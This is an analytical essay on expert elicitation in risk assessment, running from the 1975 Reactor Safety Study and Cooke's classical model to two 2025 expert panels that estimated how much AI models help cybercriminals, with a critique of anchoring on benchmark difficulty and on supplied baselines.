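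The draft of the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) appeared in August 1974 and put the chance of a core melt at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, about 60 times the one in a million that officials were used to hearing. Much of the risk came from small leaks, human error and single causes that disable several safety systems at once, rather than from the dramatic failures that had preoccupied regulators. Rasmussen, who led the study, had given the commissioners a reassuring rough estimate in 1973, before doing much of the fault-tree work, and Wellock describes that estimate as more judgement than method. Breaking the accident into parts revealed risks that the experts' overall impression had missed.

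The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which replaced the AEC as regulator, published the final study in October 1975. In its press release, the NRC said a person living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance per year of a fatal injury from a reactor accident. Critics attacked the study's data, calculations and comparisons with everyday risks, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis.

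In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the accident probabilities in the study they reviewed were too high or too low, but they were certain that its uncertainty ranges were too narrow. The study claimed accuracy to within a factor of five. The group thought this factor was too small but declined to suggest another.

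One of its examples concerned three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down, all failing together. The probability that a single rod fails is about one in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, the probability that all three fail is that number cubed, or 10⁻¹². If instead one rod failure in a hundred has a cause that disables every rod, the probability is 10⁻⁶. Rasmussen's team treated these two figures as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean:

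√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average would have given about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues called the lower bound absurd and wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They would have preferred to report credible bounds and carry them through the rest of the calculation.

The group accepted subjective probabilities in principle. It pointed out that the final odds at a racecourse are also opinions, yet they match the results remarkably well over the long run. Similarly, engineers who had worked with a type of failure for years could give useful estimates of its probability. The group worried about failures that nobody had experienced, such as the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel. It wanted analysts to identify these cases and treat any result that depended on them with extra caution.

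The NRC (1979) accepted the criticism in a policy statement on 18 January. It withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. Staff could still use the estimates to compare designs, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. But the same statement supported wider use of the method, and in reply to a letter that month the NRC denied having withdrawn support for the study. Specialists also disagreed about the direction of the error. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which draws on reviews by the power industry's research institute, argues that the study's numbers were probably far too pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of four at most.

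### Three Mile Island and after

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The study had identified this kind of accident, a small loss of coolant made worse by human error, as a major source of risk. Lewis's group had already complained that the NRC's research and regulation paid too little attention to this finding.

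The accident is much weaker evidence about the figure of one in 17,000. Lewis and colleagues cite 659 reactor-years of operation in the United States and abroad. If the study's figure were right, the chance of at least one core melt in that time would be about 4%. If the true risk were five times higher, at the edge of the study's uncertainty range, the chance would be about 18%. A single accident suggests that the estimate was too low but cannot establish it. The study's ranking of the dangers held up better than its estimate of the total risk, and a ranking is also easier to learn from, because one well-documented accident can support it.

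In April 1989 the NRC published a draft of NUREG-1150, a study of five plants that it said updated, extended and improved on the 1975 study. The new study used expert judgement much more extensively and formally. Its organisers convened panels of specialists on the physics of severe accidents, trained them in giving probabilities, recorded their reasons and averaged their probability distributions, weighting each expert equally. The NRC also commissioned a peer review of the draft, having conceded in 1979 that peer review of the earlier study had been inadequate. The NRC says that probabilistic risk assessment now plays a major role in its regulation, alongside qualitative engineering judgement.

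### When one expert dominates the average

Even when experts' estimates are weighted equally, a single expert can have most of the influence on the average. In the 1980s, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used panels to estimate earthquake hazards at nuclear plants in the eastern United States, where strong earthquakes are rare and data are scarce. One of the five ground-motion experts favoured a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the others' models, and this expert's results dominated the average.

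Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at one in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at one in 1,000. The mean is about one in 4,800, and the fifth expert's estimate accounts for 96% of it. If the other four all halved or doubled their estimates, the mean would barely change.

The NRC published new guidance in 1997, from a committee chaired by Robert Budnitz, who had also served in Lewis's group. Under it, the people running a study are meant to represent the range of views in the wider technical community, which a simple average of the panel may not do. The experts have to evaluate all the competing models rather than just defend their own, and reviewers follow the work as it proceeds. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) quotes a passage saying that an analyst might properly give an outlier on a five-person panel a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5.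 The idea is that a view held by one panellist in five may be far rarer among specialists as a whole. In the example above, this change would lower the estimate from one in 4,800 to about one in 50,000.

This remedy is flawed because an unpopular view may be correct. Cooke and Goossens call such an exercise a census because it describes what a community of experts believes. They propose weighting experts by their performance.

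### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model in the 1980s. Its name comes from classical hypothesis testing. Each expert answers the questions under study and a set of test questions, often about ten, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. The test questions have to come from the experts' own field because, according to Cooke and Goossens, performance on general-knowledge questions does not predict performance on questions in that field.

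For each quantity, an expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and one that it has a 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four intervals. A calibrated expert should find 5% of the true values in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. If p₁ to p₄ are these expected shares and s₁ to s₄ are the shares observed on N test questions, the gap between them is

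I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

where an empty interval adds nothing. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance:

calibration score = P(χ² ≥ 2N × I(s, p))

Here χ² is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 means that the answers fit the expert's stated probabilities well, and a score near 0 means that chance is unlikely to explain the poor fit.

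The information score rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the span of everyone's answers and the true value, widens it a little at both ends, and works out what share of it each of the expert's four intervals covers. If these shares are r₁ to r₄, the score for the question is

p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

and the expert's information score is the average over the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who answers 45, 50 and 55 scores 1.76. For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, analysts usually measure the widths on a logarithmic scale.

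An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores:

weight ∝ calibration score × information score

Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that maximises the combined panel's calibration multiplied by its information. With enough test questions, an expert who wants the most weight does best by stating their honest beliefs.

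A fictional example from a TU Delft course has three experts and five test questions. The four columns after each expert's name give the number of true values that fell in each of that expert's intervals.

| Expert | Lowest 5% | 5–50% | 50–95% | Highest 5% | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.00004 | 1.418 | 0.01% |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.608 | 0.558 | 43% |
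| C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.327 | 1.354 | 57% |

For expert B, the gap is 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) = 0.183. Multiplying by 2N = 10 gives 1.83, and a calibrated expert would do at least this badly 61% of the time. Expert A gave very narrow ranges that missed every time, and has practically no influence. The calibration scores differ by a factor of about 17,000 and the information scores by only 2.5, so confident answers can't make up for very poor calibration.

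Expert C gets more weight than B even though C's 90% ranges contained the truth on only three of five questions, because five questions are too few to count this heavily against C. With ten questions, the same proportions in each interval and the same information scores, C's calibration score would drop to 0.08 and B's to 0.30, and B would get 62% of the weight. The number of test questions can therefore determine which expert gets more weight.

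The analyst applies the weights to the experts' whole probability distributions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, warn against the common shortcut of averaging the endpoints of the experts' ranges. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the shortcut gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider almost certainly wrong. The Great Barrier Reef study averaged endpoints, as IDEA panels often do. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that distributions produced this way failed a calibration test at the 5% level in 18 of 33 studies.

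Good test questions are hard to write. A Dutch property firm wanted forecasts of the rents on its own buildings, so the analysts tested the experts on published office rents in large Dutch cities. They could also check the actual forecasts a year later. A less successful study, on space debris, asked experts how many tracked particles had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts did not know the subject year by year and assumed steady growth, while the real numbers varied almost at random. Their scores on those questions were little guide to how well they could forecast debris over the following decade.

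### How the experts scored

The largest set of results comes from Cooke and colleagues, who collected 49 studies conducted between 2006 and 2019 on subjects including volcanoes, ice sheets, antibiotic resistance and terrorism. Only 133 of the 516 experts (26%) had calibration scores above 5%. If all of them had been well calibrated, about 490 would have scored above that level. Most studies still had one or two experts who did.

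An equally weighted average does better than this might suggest, because combining the experts' distributions produces a wider one. Among the 45 earlier panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, the equally weighted combination had a calibration score of 5% or less in only seven. In 12 panels, the expert with the best overall score had a calibration score of 5% or less.

Performance weights did better still on the questions used to set them. In 27 of those 45 panels, the performance-weighted combination beat both equal weights and the best single expert, and in another 15 it gave all the weight to one expert. The later studies show the same pattern, with performance weights ahead in 32 of the first 33. But this test favours performance weights, because they were chosen using the answers to the same questions.

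A fairer test uses some of the questions to set the weights and the rest to score the result. Cooke and colleagues set the weights with about 80% of each study's test questions, repeated this for every possible split, and averaged the results. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, and their combined score was typically about 1.6 times that of equal weights. The ratio was 2.1 when the panel's best expert had a calibration score above 50%, and 1.2 otherwise.

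This advantage came entirely from narrower distributions. On the questions held back, the average calibration score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. Colson and Cooke consider this difference small, given how much calibration scores vary. In most uses, a far more precise answer justifies a modest loss of calibration. An assessor of catastrophic risk may disagree, because a distribution that is too narrow can leave out the outcomes that matter most.

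### The dispute over validation

Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, first asked whether performance weights would work on new questions. He removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and scored the new combination on the missing question. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng repeated the test with more studies. They found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they later analysed 40.

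Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. For example, a coin has landed heads five times and tails five times. One expert had put the chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%, so they have done equally well, and their combined forecast gives each side 50%. If one of the tails is removed, the first expert looks four times as good as the second, and the weighted forecast for tails drops to 32%. The test then scores that forecast on the removed tail. Removing a head instead would shift the weights towards the second expert, so in both cases the expert who got the missing result wrong gains weight.

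The point is fair. Some of the same bias must affect the newer test, which holds back a fifth of the questions, so performance weights came out ahead in their 42 studies despite it. The newer test has a different weakness, since a study with ten test questions leaves only two for scoring. The weights can also be very unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues found that eight experts received some weight in at least one split, and seven of them went from no weight to all of it depending on which questions the analyst used. They acknowledge that the results support the method in general but do not validate the weights in any particular study.

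They also tested whether experts differ in skill or only in luck. For each study, they shuffled the answers among the experts to create 1,000 panels in which any differences between members were pure chance. If the real experts differed only by luck, their average calibration should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, so some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty.

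Cooke and colleagues conclude that this also refutes equal weighting. That goes too far, because an analyst may believe that the experts differ and still doubt that ten questions can show by how much. The whole record also warrants caution, because Cooke co-wrote both recent validation studies and almost all the evidence concerns other test questions. The quantities the panels were convened to estimate can rarely be observed.

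The effort required is another obstacle. A full study usually took one to three months of work, according to Cooke and Goossens, and Hanea and Nane's *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* describes the method as fairly demanding. Cooke and Goossens say that experts overwhelmingly support being tested, and the resistance that was expected has apparently not occurred. They have no scientific objection to a client who prefers equal weights, provided that the equally weighted result is acceptably calibrated.

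### What is different about AI

Reactor engineers could list a plant's valves and pumps and look up how often similar parts had failed. Jackson and colleagues point out that this kind of risk assessment assumes people can identify most failure modes in advance, an assumption that doesn't suit general-purpose AI systems used in open-ended settings. There are also few past AI incidents from which to estimate the probability of each step, so many questions about AI are closer, in the terms of Lewis's group, to the rupture of a pressure vessel than to the failure of a valve.

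AI also changes much faster than reactors do. Rasmussen's team studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others. Lewis and colleagues objected that reactors differ. They gave the example of an automatic pump trip, missing from many plants, that reduced by a factor of ten the calculated chance of a core melt after a failed shutdown. An estimate for one AI model may transfer just as badly to the same model with better tools, or to its successor, which may arrive within months. An expert's record on test questions could go out of date just as quickly.

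Assessors of AI risk have no agreed set of test questions, although this problem looks easier to solve than the others. One panel in the Delft database, on information security, had ten test questions for its 13 experts, and a later panel estimated how people would respond to different doses of bioterror agents. Cooke and colleagues suggest looking for measurements that somebody has made but not published. AI developers and government institutes have plenty of these, such as results from capability tests and uplift trials, and an assessor could ask a panel to predict the results before they are published. The risk is a repeat of the space debris study, because someone who can predict a model's score on a hacking test may not know how many criminals will use the model.

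Granger Morgan, an engineer with long experience of elicitation, is more cautious. In a 2014 PNAS article on its use and abuse, Morgan argues that on some topics no experts know enough to make informed predictions, and that elicitation should follow the best available research and analysis rather than replace them. Cooke and Goossens similarly advise analysts to give up on performance weights if nobody can find test questions whose results seem relevant to the real ones, and to settle for a survey of expert opinion or a panel that balances the interested parties.

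## Two small panels on AI and cyberattacks

In 2025 SaferAI asked two panels of cybersecurity experts how much AI would help criminals. Both panels saw baselines and a ranking of test tasks, the two features of AI risk questions that seem most likely to anchor an estimate. For the first panel, the organisers published each expert's answers before and after discussion, along with many of their reasons, so readers can check the numbers for anchoring.

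### The pilot

The pilot, which Murray, Papadatos and colleagues reported in March 2025, concerned a criminal group attacking a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The group uses deceptive, tailored emails to get in, installs malware, works through the company's systems, and steals data or money or demands a ransom. The organisers divided this scenario into six parts and asked the experts about only one, the chance that the group succeeds in developing and deploying the malware. They told the experts to assume that the earlier steps had worked and that the group had full access to the model's capabilities. The estimates therefore don't measure how well a developer's safeguards would hold.

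The organisers described a model's capability using Cybench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) of 40 problems from hacking competitions. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each problem. The organisers picked five problems that had some bearing on malware, with times of 7, 42, 123, 244 and 330 minutes. For each one, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that were the hardest problem their model could solve. The organisers also gave the experts a baseline of 25%, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study.

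Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted, but two of these could not attend and two left after the first hour. The remaining seven answered every question, but the organisers excluded two of them because conversations after the workshop showed that they had misinterpreted it. The published table has answers from seven people for the first two tasks and from five for the rest, which fits this account if the extra two are the people who left early. The estimates for the most capable models therefore seem to come from five people.

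The workshop took place online and lasted two hours, with 15 minutes for each task. Experts had seven and a half minutes to read a technical description and enter a first estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half to revise it. The organisers split them into two groups, separating colleagues from the same organisation. The pilot followed the IDEA protocol but asked each expert for a single probability instead of the usual four values, so its results show how much the experts disagreed but not how unsure each of them was.

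### Two groups, two answers

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues conclude that models available at the time would raise the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to 40–65%. The table shows the final estimates from the five experts who answered for all five tasks.

| Fastest human time | Expert 1 (group A) | Expert 3 (group A) | Expert 4 (group A) | Expert 5 (group B) | Expert 7 (group B) | Mean |
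|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 28% | 28% | 25.5% | 25.5% | 27.0% |
| 42 minutes | 45% | 35% | 45% | 27% | 28% | 36.0% |
| 123 minutes | 40% | 32% | 45% | 30% | 30% | 35.4% |
| 244 minutes | 60% | 55% | 60% | 33% | 33% | 48.2% |
| 330 minutes | 70% | 70% | 75% | 38% | 38% | 58.2% |

For the hardest task, nobody's final answer was between 40% and 65%. Three experts thought such a model would nearly triple the criminals' chance of success, and two thought the model would raise that chance by about half. The reported range covers the gap between these two opinions, and a reader who saw only the range could easily mistake it for a moderate view that the panel shared.

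Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard problems would give them skills they lack. Its members also thought the harder tasks came close to real malware development. Group B argued that a competition problem is neat and isolated, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems. It added that few people know how to build a language model into an effective system. Both arguments are plausible. The groups disagreed about what a test result implies for real crime rather than about what the model can do, and the organisers conclude that more competition-style tests would not resolve this.

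It is hard to tell how much of the split the discussions caused. Dividing the five experts at random into groups of three and two would have put the three with the highest final answers together one time in ten. The experts in group A also started slightly higher. On the first task, before discussing it, they answered 27%, 30% and 35%, while the two in group B answered 25% and 25.5%. The gap between the group averages grew from about five percentage points then to 34 by the end of the workshop.

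The discussions probably contributed to this. Counting the two people who left early, experts changed 19 of their 29 answers after talking, and 16 of those changes brought them closer to the average of their group's other first answers. On the fourth task, expert 3 started at 40%, saw colleagues at 55% and 60%, and moved to 55%. Largely because of this change, the gap between the groups grew from 18 points to 25 in a single round. Discussion is meant to let experts move towards a colleague who has a good argument, and doing so is sensible. But each group heard only its own arguments, and group A never had to answer the objection that real attacks are messier than competitions.

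Murray, Papadatos and colleagues suggest treating group B's figures as a conservative lower bound on the uplift, partly because its members agreed so closely. This seems too generous, because for the last three tasks the group had two members, who could see each other's answers, and a third sceptic might well have said 28%.

### Anchoring on difficulty

Some participants told the organisers that they had felt inclined to raise their estimate with each new task, because the tasks came in order of difficulty. In the table, 17 of the 20 steps from one task to the next are upward, which seems to fit their account, but most of this would happen without any bias. If a model can solve a problem that took the best human team 244 minutes, the ranking implies that it can also solve the one that took 123. It should therefore be at least as useful to a criminal as a model that can solve nothing harder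 than the 123-minute problem, so a consistent expert would never lower their estimate from one task to the next.

Rising estimates are therefore weak evidence of anchoring on difficulty, which means basing the risk estimate on how hard a test task seems or is ranked, regardless of how relevant the task is to the harm. The experts' written reasons are better evidence. Expert 4 went from 45% to 60% on the fourth task, calling it "very impressive to me" but admitting that they didn't understand every stage of it. On the fifth task, expert 3 went up to 70% and added that this might be too high, because they were weak in the programming language involved. Expert 1 also wondered whether they were overestimating how hard the fifth task was, and graded it "a bit higher than the previous one". In each case the expert's sense of difficulty influenced the estimate to some extent, and expert 3's sense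 of difficulty partly reflected a gap in their own knowledge.

Group B's discussion helped Expert 5 see the problem. Explaining their estimate for the fifth task, the expert wrote that they should think more about whether a challenge resembled a real network and less about "is this a hard task". Their estimate still rose from 33% to 38%.

There is also evidence that the experts considered relevance. Expert 1's estimate fell from 45% on the second task to 40% on the third, although the third had taken the fastest team almost three times as long. The expert explained that the third task was more tedious than creative, and that a model able to do the second might be more useful to someone making malware. Expert 3 also gave a lower estimate for the third task, 32% compared with 35%, and thought the skill involved had limited direct use.

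Experts 1 and 3 judged each task by its connection to the crime, as a risk assessor would want. Taken literally, though, their answers are inconsistent, because the model in the third question can do everything the model in the second can. An expert who simply raises their estimate a little with each question looks coherent. This is a problem for the method, because someone checking the data for errors would be more likely to question the thoughtful answers than the mechanical ones.

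Group B's numbers are the most regular. Plotted against the fastest human time for each task, its averages all lie within two points of a straight line drawn from the first to the last, excluding the person who left early. Group A's average on the second task is nine points above the equivalent line. Many rising series of five numbers would look fairly straight, so this proves little. Still, it is curious that the experts who doubted that the tasks mattered followed the solving times more closely than those who found the tasks impressive.

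### What solving time measures

The fastest human time is an attractive measure of difficulty because it comes from real competitions and applies to every task. The experts had only a few minutes to read each technical description, so they may also have found this figure the easiest part to take in. Several mention it in their reasons, though not always with confidence. Expert 4 suspected that the time for the third task was a misleading measure of its difficulty.

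Participants pointed out that a task can take people a long time because it is tedious, or because it depends on some small piece of specialised knowledge. A model may do a tedious task easily, since models don't get bored, and its training data may have included the specialised knowledge. The measure is also based on the fastest team in a competition, which may have been unusually good or lucky, so it is a poor guide to how long an ordinary professional would need.

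The times are a reasonable guide, on average, to how hard tasks are for models. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in autumn 2025, solved about 99% of the tasks with times under 21 minutes, 50% of those between 21 and 90 minutes, and 14% of those above 90. Because the model failed half of the middle group but still solved some of the hardest tasks, it has no single "hardest task it can solve", which is the quantity the pilot's question depended on.

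The experts also asked whether the model could solve the task every time or only once, and whether it needed several attempts. They wanted to know how well the company defended itself, how much time the criminals had, and how skilled the criminals were at using language models. The organisers noticed that the experts were making slightly different assumptions, so they may disagree in the table partly because they were picturing different attacks.

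### What the supplied baseline did

Everyone in the pilot knew that the assumed chance of success without AI was 25%. None of the 58 estimates in the published table is below that, and several are only just above it, such as 25.1% and 25.5%. Nobody would arrive at such figures by considering an attack from scratch, so the experts who gave them evidently started from the baseline and added a small amount for the model's help.

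Starting from the baseline was reasonable, since the question was about a change from it. The baseline also helped Expert 4 picture the attacker, whom the written scenario had described only vaguely. Expert 4 reasoned that criminals who already succeed a quarter of the time probably have the skills that the first task tests, so a model with those skills would add little.

However, the format gives experts no way to disagree with the baseline. Suppose an expert thinks that such groups succeed 10% of the time without AI and would succeed 20% of the time with a strong model, which doubles the risk. Given a baseline of 25%, they can answer 20%, which would suggest that AI hinders the criminals, 35%, which adds their ten-point increase to the baseline, or 50%, which preserves the doubling. The pilot's instructions don't specify which to choose, and the highest answer is 2.5 times the lowest.

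The largest change in the study was also a move towards the baseline. On the first task, expert 6 in group B initially answered 75%, while the other two members of the group answered 25% and 25.5%. After five minutes of discussion, expert 6 answered 30%. The table doesn't include reasons for either answer. The expert may have misread the question, as at least two other participants did, in which case the discussion corrected a mistake, as it often did in the Great Barrier Reef study. Or the expert may have held an unusual view and dropped it after seeing that both colleagues' answers and the organisers' own figure were lower. On the next task, expert 6's first answer was 25.1%, the lowest first answer anyone gave. By then the expert may have understood the question, or may have learned what sort of answer the group expected.

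### A model of a whole ransomware attack

The second panel estimated every important part of an attack instead of a single step. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine risk models of cyberattacks and a panel that worked on one of them. That model covers a scenario in which criminal groups of about ten people, each with roughly $1 million in resources, attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. The groups steal a company's data and encrypt its systems, then demand a ransom to restore access and keep the data private.

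The yearly risk is again the product of the number of groups, their yearly attempts, the chance of success and the harm. The chance of success is itself a product, because an attack must get through a series of stages. The table lists the ten risk factors the experts estimated, with the baseline for each.

| Risk factor | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 10 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 |
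| Getting into the network | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining higher access rights | 70% |
| Reaching other machines | 65% |
| Encrypting the data | 80% |
| Getting the victim to pay | 30% |
| Ransom, if the victim pays | $550,000 |
| Victim's recovery cost | $650,000 |

Four further stages, such as finding the valuable files and sending them out of the network, already had baselines of 85% or 90%. The organisers kept these fixed to save effort. Multiplying the probabilities for the nine technical stages gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds, whether or not the victim then pays. Ten groups each making 200 attempts a year would succeed 128 times. At about $0.8 million per success, the total cost would be roughly $102 million a year.

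Because the four easy stages are fixed and together have a 59% chance of success, the model could not put the overall chance above 59%, even if AI made every other stage certain. This ceiling is about nine times the baseline and may never matter, but it comes from a decision about the experts' workload, and nobody on the panel estimated it.

Each baseline combines data with a good deal of judgement. The figure of ten groups starts from an estimated 700 ransomware "affiliates", who carry out attacks with tools rented from larger gangs. The modellers assume that about 200 of these are groups of the right size, that 40% of those attack companies of this size, and that 40% of that subset both steal and encrypt data. About 29% of ransomware attacks begin in the way the scenario describes, which reduces the number to roughly ten. The result ranges from one group under less favourable assumptions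 to 40 under more favourable ones.

The figure of 200 attempts is a compromise between three calculations, which gave 150, 350 and 400. The calculation that gave 350 divides the reported three or four successful attacks per person per year by a 10% chance of success. If the modellers had used their own figure of 6.4%, they would have got about 550, above the top of their range for this factor. But scaling up the ransoms in the model to everyone thought to be in the business gives about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, reported for 2024.

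### How the second panel worked

The organisers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated each of the ten factors for five levels of AI capability, which makes 50 estimates. For each estimate, they gave IDEA's usual four values and a written reason, and they did all of this twice. They worked in their own time, and superforecasters led a discussion of their estimates and reasons at an online workshop in between. A complete round of this kind can take up to a month of part-time work.

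The companion paper on method also defines the capability levels better. Murray, Barrett and colleagues tell experts that a model's hardest task is one it solves more than nine times out of ten, that it can also solve the easier tasks, and that it will usually fail at harder ones. This clears up whether solving a task once is enough, which pilot participants had asked. The paper also encourages experts to infer such a model's broader abilities instead of focusing on the particular skills a task requires.

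That last instruction is defensible. A model that can solve a very hard problem in one area is probably good at related things, and an expert who ignored this would underestimate the model. But following the instruction also means treating difficulty as a sign of general ability. If experts then give higher estimates for harder tasks of doubtful relevance, they are doing as instructed, and it is almost impossible to tell how much of the increase is sound inference and how much is anchoring on difficulty.

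The problem is worst for the factors that have least to do with hacking. The second study used Cybench for five factors and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid a reward, for the other five. Neither benchmark tests negotiation, yet the experts had to estimate how often victims would pay, and how much, given a model that could solve a particular Cybench task. Murray, Quarks and colleagues concede that ransom size probably has little connection with either benchmark. The five questions about ransoms differed only in the test task, so an expert who wanted to give five different answers could base them on little except how hard each task looked.

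BountyBench also has no solving times, so the organisers had a language model rank its tasks by difficulty in four ways, for example by repeatedly picking the easiest task left. They combined the four rankings by adding up each task's positions, and compared the result with a cybersecurity expert's ranking of some of the tasks. Estimates of uplift rose more steeply with difficulty for the BountyBench factors than for the Cybench ones. This may be because BountyBench is more relevant to the crime, or because the five tasks chosen from it cover a wider range of difficulty. The study cannot separate these explanations, partly because the two benchmarks were paired with different factors.

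Unlike the pilot, the second study showed the experts all the tasks at once. The organisers suspect this may have strengthened the effect of task order by encouraging experts to give steadily rising answers, although the chance to go back and compare might have been expected to weaken it. The total risk implied by the human estimates did rise with every step in difficulty.

### Where the nine experts disagreed

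The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the cost of an attack, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the tasks became harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Some of this must reflect real uncertainty about what very capable models would change. But Murray, Quarks and colleagues point out that a probability cannot exceed 100%. A stage with a baseline probability of 80% can improve by a quarter at most, whereas the number of criminal groups could double or increase twentyfold.

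The narrow spread of the probabilities can therefore hide a serious disagreement. If one expert thinks AI would raise the success rate of a stage to 90% and another says 99%, their estimates are only nine percentage points apart. But the first expects the defence to stop one attempt in ten, and the second expects it to stop one in a hundred. That tenfold difference matters to a company deciding whether the defence is worth paying for.

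The organisers also looked at whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average. For each expert they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the ranges always widen as the distance from the average grows and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. The results ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. The rationale is that experts have a reason to be less sure when equally well-informed colleagues disagree with them, so a high correlation suggests that an expert takes this disagreement into account.

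This does not measure calibration, because there were no true values to compare the ranges with, and the organisers acknowledge that the whole group could be far off. An expert who is confident for good reason, and right when the other eight are wrong, would score badly, while someone whose ranges are all far too narrow could score very well. If an expert gives a range of one point either side of the best guess when that guess is ten points from the group average, and half a point either side when it is five points away, the correlation would be perfect even though every range would miss the average.

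The difference in units could also inflate the correlation. Costs run to hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the ranges and the distances from the average are both large numbers, while for probabilities both are small. If the calculation pooled the two kinds of answer without adjusting for scale, the correlation would be positive even for an expert who ignored the group. The organisers describe a simple subtraction and mention no adjustment.

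One expert's estimate for a factor was only a third of the baseline, which would imply that AI makes the criminals much less capable. The organisers suggest that the expert may have ignored the baseline, but the expert may instead have disagreed with it. For example, someone who believes that a group makes 50 attempts a year without AI and would make 67 with it expects an increase of about a third. If the supplied baseline is 200, the same answer looks like a fall of two thirds. Asking each expert for their own baseline first would show which had happened.

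The other expert gave the same estimate for all five tasks on one risk factor. The organisers mention this because it broke the pattern of harder tasks leading to higher uplift. The expert may have been tired, with 50 estimates to fill in. But for a factor such as the size of ransoms, giving the same estimate regardless of task difficulty may be the most sensible answer.

### Reviewing a finished model

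The panel worked on only one of the nine risk models. For the other eight, Murray, Quarks and colleagues estimated the uplift with experts simulated by a language model, and human experts mainly reviewed existing numbers. One specialist checked each baseline model, and the modellers usually accepted the proposed changes. One expert also checked all the simulated estimates for implausible values.

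The organisers worry that reviewers shown a finished model may anchor on its numbers. Block and Harper's experiment suggests the worry is justified, because people who saw someone else's guesses felt more certain without becoming more accurate. The organisers suggest having several experts build their own models and then reconcile them, which would be more expensive.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues ran a small check on the reviews. They gave one cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified, along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. They take this as a sign that the process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks.

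The result is encouraging, and most risk assessors have not tried as much. But a reviewer who catches three errors out of three could still, at 95% confidence, have a long-run catch rate as low as 37%. The check also tests something slightly different from anchoring. A reviewer may reject a figure that is clearly wrong and still accept 60% for a stage they would have put at 40% if asked first. To detect that, the organisers would need to collect the reviewer's own estimates before showing them the model, or give two reviewers different plausible numbers for the same stages.

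### When models outgrow the test

To use the experts' answers, a modeller has to decide which of the five capability levels a real model has reached. The experts' estimates assume that a model can solve every task up to a certain difficulty and none reliably beyond it. The best published result on BountyBench at the time of the second study didn't fit this pattern. An OpenAI system had solved five of the 47 tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty, counting from the easiest. The modellers added up these five positions to get 113, which falls between the totals for the 14 easiest tasks (105) and the 15 easiest (120). They therefore treated the system as one that could solve the first 14, although it had failed 12 of those 14 and solved three much harder tasks.

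On Cybench, the modellers estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve tasks that took the fastest humans up to about 45 minutes. The human panel had not considered a task at that level, so the modellers used the experts' answers for the closest easier task, which took 11 minutes. Because there are only five levels, a model can improve considerably before its estimated risk changes, and the estimate then jumps when the model reaches the next level.

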